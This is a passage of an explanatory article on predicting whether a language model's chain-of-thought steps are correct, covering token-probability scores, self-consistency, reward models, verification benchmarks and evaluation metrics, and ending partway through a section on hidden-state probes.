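# Predicting whether a chain of thought is correct from outputs, activations and computational graphs

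## What exactly is being predicted, and how is success measured?

A large language model can write out its working before it answers a problem. The working from one attempt is called a chain of thought, or trace, and it divides into steps, such as lines, numbered items or paragraphs. A step can be wrong because the model miscalculates, forgets a condition of the problem, or draws a conclusion that does not follow. Chain-of-thought verification is the attempt to predict such failures. A verifier is any procedure that scores how likely a step or a whole trace is to be correct. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts, to decide which answers to trust, to reward sound steps during training and to study why a model fails.

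Verifiers differ in their inputs and in what they predict, so two studies of "correctness" may have measured different things.

### What a verifier can read

A model writes a trace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, is typical. It has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which every layer updates. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the result for that token alone. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. A 300-token trace therefore produces nearly 10,000 hidden states.

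Output-based verifiers use only the model's text, repeated samples for the same question, or the token probabilities. Activation-based verifiers use hidden states, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from them. Graph-based verifiers use an attribution graph, a weighted directed graph that estimates how the tokens and the active parts of the network contributed to the model's next token. The main example is Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026). CRV replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using many features, few of them active at once. It then classifies each step by the structure of the graph that those features form.

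Many papers call these levels of access black-box, gray-box and white-box, but they differ on where token probabilities belong. Zhao and colleagues count them as black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts them under gray-box, together with activations, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) calls the methods that use them white-box. The classification matters in practice because someone who can read a model's text often cannot get its probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In a thread on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had.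 A model's ordinary customers may therefore be unable to use an output-based verifier that needs probabilities.

### Four targets

Suppose a model is asked how many pens Maya has after she buys 4 boxes of 12, gives away 15 pens and then buys 10 more. The answer is 43. In attempt A, the model writes 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 15 = 31, then 31 + 10 = 41. Step 2 is wrong because 48 − 15 = 33, and step 3 adds correctly to the wrong number. In attempt B, the model makes the same error in step 2 but then writes 31 + 10 = 43, a second error that cancels the first and makes the final answer correct.

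| Target | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | wrong | right |
| Locally valid step (steps 1, 2, 3) | right, wrong, right | right, wrong, wrong |
| First wrong step | step 2 | step 2 |
| Correct answer still reachable: fresh continuations that end in 43, after steps 1, 2, 3 (invented) | 8/8, 2/8, 0/8 | 8/8, 2/8, 8/8 |

Final-answer correctness is a property of the whole trace, whereas a single step is locally valid if it follows from what came before. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) describe a model that quotes a wrong population figure for Texas and concludes that Texas has more people than California. They count the conclusion as logically correct because it follows from the figures, and they judge the false figure separately. Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey of the field, *Evaluating Step-by-step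 Reasoning Traces*, makes the same distinction between validity and groundedness, which is whether a step is true to the information in the question. Its other criteria are coherence (whether a step uses only things the trace has already introduced) and utility (whether it helps to reach the answer).

Once a trace contains an error, it is hard to judge whether later steps are valid. Step 3 of attempt A correctly adds 31 and 10 to get 41, but Maya never had 31 pens. Many researchers avoid this problem by asking only for the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 mathematical solutions designed for this task, and CRV's training data also stop at the first error. A verifier that scores every step can do the task by applying a threshold. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, the first step to score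 below 0.5 is the predicted error, and a solution with no such step counts as correct. ProcessBench reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that approves nearly everything scores poorly. A model that accepts 95% of sound solutions but locates only 4% of the errors gets an F1 of about 8%.

The remaining target is the probability that a continuation of a partial trace ends correctly, which Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) call the continuation value in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They estimate it by sampling K fresh continuations, known as rollouts, and calculating the fraction that reach the right answer, called the rollout rate. In the invented example, the rate after step 2 is 2/8, or 0.25, because the model sometimes notices the slip and recalculates. The rate is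 the same for both attempts because their first two steps are identical. In attempt B, the invalid third step then raises the rate to 1, so an invalid step can still make a correct answer more likely. The rate also depends on the model, and a stronger one might recover from step 2 every time.

These distinctions matter most on hard problems, because the targets nearly always agree on easy ones. Zheng and colleagues had experts inspect solutions that ended in the correct answer. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of those solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems, but the share rose with difficulty for all the models they examined.

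Studies also define a "step" differently. Many split the text at blank lines, so a step may be a long paragraph from one model and a single equation from another. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to re-space the solutions so that each paragraph held one complete step of reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues, who work with much longer traces, merge paragraphs until each step has at least 400 tokens, so a single step can contain both an error and its correction.

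### Where the labels come from

A verifier that learns from examples, or that anyone wants to test, needs labels, and every source of labels has its own typical fault.

Checking the final answer against a reference is easy and, in mathematics, mostly uncontroversial. However, this check passes attempt B and doesn't show which step of attempt A failed. Researchers still often apply the final answer's label to every step, as Subhnil and colleagues do for one of their probes. Step 1 of attempt A would then be labeled incorrect in the training data, even though it is correct.

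Programs can check steps directly where the task is formal enough. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends such checks over judgements of plausibility, and lists arithmetic verification, proof checking and replaying an agent's tool calls. But a program tests only what it was written to test. One that compares values, as CRV's does for its synthetic tasks, will pass a wrong simplification that happens to have the right value. This can easily happen in Boolean logic, where there are only two values. For example, if "True or False" is miscopied as "True or True", the value is still true.

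Human judges can handle ordinary language, but they are slow and they disagree. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more were added if needed to get three who agreed. About 30% of solutions were discarded for lack of agreement. Jacovi and colleagues' annotators also had modest agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Discarding disputed cases makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also makes the benchmark easier than the real task, because only cases that experts could agree on remain.

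A language model can judge at far greater scale, and most of CRV's labels depend on one. But the judge makes its own mistakes, and some evidence suggests that it misses errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used judge labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each written step. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the PRM accepted 99% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 44% of the flawed ones.

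Labeling steps with rollouts requires the correct final answer and a lot of compute, but no experts or judge. The usual "hard" label, which *SCAN* (2025) gives as a formula, marks a step as correct if at least one rollout from it succeeds, while a "soft" label records the fraction that succeed. The hard rule marks step 2 of attempt A as correct, even though it is wrong, because two of its eight rollouts recovered. It can also mark a sound step on a hard problem as wrong if the model fails to solve the problem in the few rollouts it gets. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that wrong steps are marked correct more often when models re-examine their own work. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mislabeling to the fact that rollouts estimate the chance of future success, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge the current step.

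Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the confusion makes PRMs less accurate. They labelled the same 860,000 responses with rollouts and with a judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 40.1 with rollout labels and 46.5 with judge labels. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples reached 56.5, although those samples covered only MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PRM on only the responses for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data. It clearly beat the PRM trained on all the rollout labels.

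### Scoring a verifier

Most studies report a ranking measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors a verifier catches against the share of correct items it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area equals the probability that a random incorrect item gets a higher error score than a random correct one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

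Suppose that two wrong steps have error scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three right steps have 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong step with each right one gives six pairs. Both wrong steps score higher than the right steps at 0.3 and 0.1, but lower than the one at 0.8. The wrong step therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

The same five scores give two other common measures. FPR@95 is the share of correct items that a verifier wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the errors, so lower is better. With only two errors, the verifier must catch both, which requires a threshold of 0.4. It then also flags the correct step at 0.8, so FPR@95 is 1/3. AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong items that the verifier flags. The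 verifier must flag two steps to catch the error at 0.7, for a precision of 1/2, and three steps to catch both errors, for a precision of 2/3. Each error accounts for half of the recall, so the area is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.58.

AUROC can look good when errors are rare because it compares wrong items with right items in pairs, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of each. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and a verifier flags 9 of them along with a tenth of the correct steps. This is consistent with an AUROC of 0.9, but 99 of the verifier's 108 flags are false. AUPR exposes this problem because its baseline, the score of a verifier that ignores its input, is roughly the error rate. In CRV's arithmetic data, where 1.2% of steps are wrong, the baseline is 0.012. CRV's AUPR there is 0.29, which is far above the baseline but much less impressive at first sight than its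 AUROC of 0.92. Because the baseline changes with the error rate, AUPR values from datasets with different error rates can't be compared directly.

AUROC and AUPR don't measure whether a verifier's scores are accurate as probabilities. A verifier is calibrated if, among the steps to which it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% are correct. Halving every score would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged, because the steps would still be ranked in the same order. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the verifier's raw scores by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. Calibration is an average, though, and Subhnil and colleagues found a well-calibrated probe that still missed most failures of certain kinds.

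Scores can also be compared directly only when the methods predict the same thing. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.783 on GSM8K as an improvement on CRV's 0.702. But the 0.783 is for predicting whether a trace ends in the right answer, while the 0.702 is for predicting whether a single step is wrong, so the difference doesn't show which method detects errors better.

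### One problem or many

A high AUROC may also reflect only a verifier's ability to separate easy problems from hard ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the easy question and one on the hard question. A verifier gives every answer to the easy question a confidence of 1 and every answer to the hard question a confidence of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because the verifier gives all answers to the same question the same confidence.

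Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

Here λ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs compare attempts at the same question and have an AUROC of 0.5, while the verifier orders 81 of the other 82 correctly, which gives 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9. In real data λ tends to be very small. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and science questions, and about 99% of their pairs compare attempts at different questions. One of their measures of token-level certainty had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but a same-question AUROC of 0.583. If a study collects only one attempt per question, λ is zero, and its AUROC cannot distinguish information about the attempt from information about the question.

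Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score does not use the trace being judged, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers on hidden-state probes report. He then rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from the hidden states of the first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when attempts were compared only with others at the same problem. Little reasoning has happened by the fourth token, so a probe later in the trace might do better. His advice to report a baseline that uses only the question, or to evaluate within problems, applies more widely.

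Within-problem evaluation also has drawbacks. It needs many attempts per problem and excludes every problem that the model always or never solves. Only 22 of the 128 problems in Bulut's reconstruction had enough variation to use. The test is also hard. In *ReasonOps* (2026), a model that reread its own traces and predicted whether they were correct scored only 0.512.

The right evaluation depends on how the verifier will be used. Choosing the best of several answers to one question requires within-problem discrimination, and a pooled score is nearly irrelevant. A verifier that detects only difficulty can work well for deciding which questions should get more compute or human attention. Zhou and colleagues used certainty near the start of a response to set how many responses to sample, and certainty near the end to weight the votes among them. Compared with sampling a fixed 256 responses per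 question, the method generated 82.4% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%.

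## How much can be told from the output alone?

The verifiers that need the least extra computation use numbers the model already computes. Before it picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. If the model spreads its probability over several tokens, it may be about to make a mistake.

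### Token probabilities

In the faulty step of attempt A, the model writes 48 − 15 = 31. In a simplified case where only three tokens can follow the equals sign, with logits of 6 for "31", 3 for "33" and 1 for "32", their probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. Four common scores each reduce such a distribution to one number. In the formula for perplexity, n is the number of tokens scored (here 1) and p(xₜ) is the probability of the token the model wrote.

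| Score | Formula | Value here | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | max pᵢ | 0.95 | low |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ)) | 1.06 | high |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0.23 | high |
| Energy | −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) | −6.05 | high |

Definitions of perplexity vary slightly. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes it from the probability of the most likely token. It also leaves out the exponential, but this doesn't change the ranking.

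Energy is the only one of these scores that depends on the overall size of the logits. If all three logits were lower by 2, the probabilities would stay the same but the energy would rise to −4.05. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score for spotting images unlike those in a classifier's training data. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. In one example from the paper, the classifier's top probability was 1.0 for a familiar kind of image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar kind, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

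In the pen example, the wrong answer has a probability of 95%, so the error doesn't show up in the first three scores. A token's probability estimates how likely the text is to continue that way, not whether the equation is true. Once the model has written "31", it can add 10 correctly and with high probability, so the rest of the trace may look normal too. Probability can also drop when nothing is wrong. If a sentence could equally well begin with "Maya" or "She", the model splits the probability between them. Wang and colleagues add that language models overestimate the probability of almost all text, even ill-formed text, because they are trained to avoid giving a low probability to anything in the data.

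Zhao and colleagues tested these scores on single steps by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as baselines for CRV. On GSM8K, energy had an AUROC of 0.63, while maximum probability (with and without temperature scaling), perplexity and entropy had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57. On synthetic arithmetic, energy reached 0.76 and the others 0.60 to 0.62. Energy may do better on arithmetic because unfamiliar calculations produce smaller logits, but this can't be the full explanation, since on Boolean expressions energy scored 0.51, about chance, and the others 0.54 to 0.59.

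Even the 0.76 is of little practical use. With an FPR@95 of 74% and so few wrong steps in the data, energy would flag more than 60 correct steps for every wrong one it caught.

Zhao and colleagues describe the scores as computed at the final token of each step, which may be some distance from the wrong number, so scoring every token might do better. (On one token, maximum probability and the perplexity of Wang and colleagues would rank all steps identically. The reported AUROCs differ slightly, so the code may in fact have averaged over several tokens.)

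### Asking the model about its own answer

Anyone who can send a model a message can ask how confident it is, which takes one more query. This stated confidence helps only if the model can recognize its errors and its rating reflects that. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, rate its own solutions to mathematics problems. It gave correct solutions an average of 4.87 out of 5 and wrong ones 4.55. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.674, no better than the 0.676 for the solution's log-probability, which requires no extra query.

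In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a more graded measure, P(True). They show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to "true". Because the judgment is a single token, its probability isn't split among alternative wordings. P(True) requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

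The method assumes that recognizing a wrong answer is easier than avoiding one, which seems partly true. The models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, which had up to 52 billion parameters, could separate their right answers from their wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, and larger models did so better. However, the models tended to rate their own samples as plausible. P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples, and adding more examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model several of its other answers first also helped, perhaps because it could compare them. The method has a weakness with reasoning errors, because a model that computes 48 − 15 as 31 while solving the problem may well do so again while checking it.

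Self-consistency scores traces without asking for a judgment. The user samples several traces for the same question and scores each by the share of traces that reach the same final answer. If seven of ten traces end in 43, two in 41 and one in 37, a trace that ends in 41 gets 0.2. The method relies on correct reasoning leading to one answer and errors leading to many. Slips in subtraction probably do lead to different answers, because many wrong numbers are possible, but a shared misreading leads to the same wrong answer each time. If most traces overlook that Maya buys 10 more pens, they all end in 33 and get the highest score.

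Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on 200 problems. Self-consistency with five samples had an AUROC of 0.823, against 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for stated confidence. The comparison used one trace per problem, so these figures may partly reflect how well each method detects difficult problems. In a separate test with twelve samples per problem, at least one sample was correct for 88% of problems, but the majority answer was correct for only 75%. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 91% and 75%. In both cases, the correct answer appeared among the samples but lost the vote on roughly one problem in seven.

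Users of self-consistency must also choose how to generate answers and how to compare them. Some versions rephrase the question instead of sampling repeatedly, and some compare the meaning of answers instead of matching them exactly. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of rephrasing with two ways of measuring agreement, on two models and four kinds of task, and no combination was best in every case. More fundamentally, self-consistency checks only the final answer, so it accepts attempt B, and it is hard to apply to proofs, which have no short final answer to compare.

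### Models that grade the text

Another approach is to train a second model to judge the solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K. They sampled many solutions to each training problem, labeled each as correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the label. For a new problem, the verifier ranked a set of candidate solutions and the system returned the top one. Researchers now call such a verifier an outcome reward model (ORM). It trains on many varied attempts, so it can learn to recognize typical errors, but its training labels don't show where an error is.

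For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps of solutions to MATH problems for correctness, and released the labels as PRM800K. Given up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, a PRM trained on such labels chose a correct one for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for an ORM.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes a typical PRM design. A special marker follows every step, the PRM processes the whole text, and a small network converts the hidden state at each marker into a probability r that the step is correct. These hidden states belong to the PRM, not to the model that wrote the solution, so a PRM is an output-based verifier and can grade a person's work as easily as a model's.

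Human labels often stop at the first error. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of attempt A the scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because step 1 must be right and step 2 wrong. The same reasoning gives 0.10 for step 1, 0.16 for step 3 and 0.11 for no error. The correct label is step 2, so training increases the 0.63. The score for step 3 doesn't affect that number, so the PRM never has to learn whether a correct sum with a wrong number counts as an error.

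With soft rollout labels, the target y for step 2 is 0.25. Training minimizes the cross-entropy −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r). This is lowest when r equals y, so the PRM learns to estimate the chance of eventual success.

Generating the rollouts takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for labels that need less. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) measures how much a step raises the log-probability of the correct answer, then subtracts the average rise for several wrong answers. This method took 16% as long as labeling with eight rollouts and generated 2% as many tokens. A process reward model trained on the new labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, compared with 38.8 for one trained on rollout labels.

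Gadetsky and colleagues go further and train a PRM without step labels or correct answers. They insert plus and minus signs after the steps of a solution to mark a possible first error, then use an ordinary language model's probabilities for those signs to score how plausible the marking is. The model scores many solutions in one prompt, which makes its judgments more reliable. The PRM then learns to predict the markings that score well. It located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging each solution separately.

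Other verifiers write a critique before giving a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls them generative PRMs. The score is often the probability of "yes" at the end of the critique, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A general-purpose model can do the same job without special training when prompted to check a solution, and is then usually called a judge or critic. Writing a critique lets the verifier recalculate 48 − 15 instead of spotting the error at a glance.

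Most PRMs score a step using only the problem and the steps so far. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that also uses its own verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later ones. It placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Much of the improvement came from traces in which the model explores a doubtful idea and then corrects it. A verifier without the later text often mistakes such an idea for the first error. However, GPRM's verifier can't score a step until the rest of the solution exists, so a system that uses it to guide a step-by-step search must first complete every candidate.

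### From step scores to a trace score

A PRM's user has to combine its step scores to choose between whole traces, and the result depends on the rule for combining them. The table gives three invented examples.

| Step scores | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 for each of eight steps | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
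| 0.95, 0.4, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The product ranks the three-step trace above the eight-step one, although every step of the longer trace has a higher score. This is partly justified, because a longer trace has more chances to go wrong. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is free of errors. But if the PRM scores correct steps slightly too low, the underestimate compounds with every step. The minimum depends much less on length, but it uses only the lowest step score, which makes it sensitive to a single mistaken score. The geometric mean can hide one bad step among many good ones.

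Taking the last score makes sense for a PRM trained on rollouts, because its score after the final step already estimates whether the answer is right. Multiplying the scores would count the same risk many times. If the PRM was trained to judge each step on its own, the last score doesn't reflect errors in earlier steps, as in the third row.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how much the rule for combining step scores matters in practice. Zheng took fixed sets of 32 solutions per problem from GSM8K and MATH, deleted one step from one solution, rescored it, and checked whether the system now chose a different solution. In all 14 pairings of seven scoring models with two datasets, the choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. It also changed more often under the product than under the minimum, by an average of 10.1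 points, and the last score, by an average of 12.7. This is expected, because removing a factor below 1 makes a product larger, so deleting a step can raise a solution's score.

The effect on accuracy was far smaller. With a PRM from Qwen and the unedited solutions, the product and the geometric mean each selected a correct answer to 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH, the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean selected 369. The two rules chose different solutions to 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems. Usually both solutions ended in the right answer, so comparing final answers would not show which rule picks the better reasoning.

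### How good are the best text verifiers?

This literature relies mainly on three benchmarks of mathematical reasoning. ProcessBench, described earlier, tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in solutions that models wrote. Song, Su and colleagues' *PRMBench* (2025) uses correct solutions into which a language model has inserted errors of specified types, such as circular logic or a missing condition, and the verifier must judge every step. PRMBench's overall score averages two F1 values, one for detecting correct steps and one for detecting incorrect steps.

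*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) is the hardest of the three. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended response, so a verifier can't just look for a known answer.

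The labeling rules are also stricter. A step is wrong if it relies on an unjustified claim or an earlier error, so step 3 of attempt A would count as wrong. The metric, balanced F1, is ProcessBench's F1 applied to single steps as well as whole solutions.

The table combines results from Pandit and colleagues and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues. A dash means that neither of them gives a score.

| Verifier | ProcessBench, first error | PRMBench, every step | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
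|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (judge) | – | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| o1-mini (judge) | 87.9 | 68.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 61.9 | 66.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B (judge) | 58.0 | – | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| GPRM-14B (generative PRM) | 75.8 | 74.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 78.3 | – | 37.3 | 35.5 |

o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, has the top score on ProcessBench, ahead of every model trained specifically to grade steps. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in the benchmark's first results, process reward models (PRMs) often did worse than models prompted to act as critics, particularly on harder problems.

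The order is different on PRMBench, where GPRM-14B leads o1-mini by almost six points. This may partly reflect its training, which included solutions with deliberately inserted errors, much like those in the benchmark. Small differences on PRMBench mean little, since Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list a score of 70.3 for the same Gemini model that *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists at 68.8. One of the nine categories checks whether a verifier accepts several valid solutions to one problem, and most of the stronger verifiers score above 99 on it, so it barely separates them.

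Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify at finding the first error, and Llama 3.3 70B falls from 58.0 to almost zero. Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models, and a higher standard of proof, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes to the drop.

Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker judges fail by approving nearly every step. The ProcessBench results show the same tendency. Llama 3.3 70B located 72.5% of first errors on GSM8K but 28.2% on Omni-MATH, and it accepted over 90% of the sound solutions in both.

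Telling a judge to be stricter does not reliably help. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a prompt for ProcessBench that tells the judge to be "as critical as possible". On Hard2Verify, this prompt did not improve a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B.

Judges score considerably higher when they reason more before giving a verdict. The step-level score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. The smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9. But when Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller model, the score hardly changed. This fits the assumption behind self-consistency, which is that mistakes vary between samples. If a judge approves a bad step because it never examines it closely, it will repeat the mistake in every verdict, and voting won't correct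 it.

How well a model finds the first error also depends on the prompt. GPT-5 scored 75.7 when it had to label every step and 69.7 when it had to give only the position of the error. Labeling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B by almost twelve.

On most Hard2Verify problems, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged more of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is somewhat encouraging for supervising strong models with weaker ones, but stronger models' errors were harder to find. All three judges caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest at writing solutions, more easily than mistakes by the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72 and, as a judge, approved most of what it read.

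These scores date from 2025 or earlier, and models have since become much better at mathematics, so current judges probably do better than GPT-5 did. Later work still uses the benchmark. For example, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) ran its Hard2Verify experiments with GPT-5.4-mini.

The clearest recent results for frontier judges come from a different kind of task, checking whether AI agents have met a list of criteria. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) evaluates a verifier called Sauron on this task, with criteria that cover both the result and how the agent reached it. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron had an F1 of 0.96. Out of about 2,600 criteria, it wrongly marked 21 as met and 44 as unmet. Its F1 was 0.95 with Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.94 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

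GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 0.97 on the 411 criteria about process. This score can't be compared with GPT-5's 85.8 on Hard2Verify, because it is the usual F1, based on precision and recall, unlike Hard2Verify's, and because checking whether an agent followed a procedure is a different task from finding a gap in a proof.

### What a verdict can explain

A PRM that outputs only a number can flag a suspicious step but can't give a reason. A judge that writes a critique can explain the error. For attempt A, it can point to step 2, recalculate 48 − 15 as 33, and note that step 3 inherits the error. On harder problems, the explanation may concern logic. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equation held in general after proving it for only one input. Human experts noted that the equality "holds only at one point", but Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the problem.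 A critique may also be wrong, so someone still has to check it, but it gives them a specific claim to check.

Neither the critique nor the number explains what happened inside the model that made the error. The model may have written 48 − 15 = 31 because it subtracted badly. Or it may have retrieved 17 from the problem instead of 15, computed 48 − 17 = 31, and then copied the 15 correctly when it wrote out the equation. A judge sees the same line of text in both cases. A developer could change the numbers, sample again and see which errors recur, and this might favor one explanation over the other. But it would only show the conditions under which the error appears, not the computation that produces it. Zhao and colleagues built CRV for developers who want to debug that computation and have full access to the model.

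## How does a probe read correctness from hidden states?

A developer with full access to a model can start with a probe, which is much simpler than a computational graph. The model has already computed its hidden states, so the developer can save them and train the probe on them without changing the model. This experiment only tests whether right and wrong reasoning leave different patterns in the hidden states.

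### Building a linear probe

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the developer might collect a few thousand problems with known answers, sample several traces for each, and label the traces or their steps by one of the methods described earlier. The developer would then divide the problems, rather than the traces, into training, validation and test sets. Otherwise, traces for the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe could score well by identifying the problem.

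The developer then decides which hidden states to save. The last token of each step is a natural choice, because attention lets that token use information from the whole step and everything before it. Each token has 33 hidden states, one from before the first layer and one from after each of the 32 layers, and it is rarely obvious which will work best. Developers often train a separate probe on each and keep the one with the best validation score. They should not use the test set to choose, because the best of 33 noisy scores is probably slightly too high.

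The simplest probe is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the step is correct. Training can start with all the weights at zero. Each example has a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The update for each example adds (y − p)h to w and (y − p) to b, both multiplied by a learning rate.

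Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and that in attempt A at the pen problem these are (2, 1) after step 1, a correct step, and (0.5, 1.5) after step 2, a wrong one. With a learning rate of 1, the first two updates are as follows.

| Updates | w | b | p for step 1 (right) | p for step 2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
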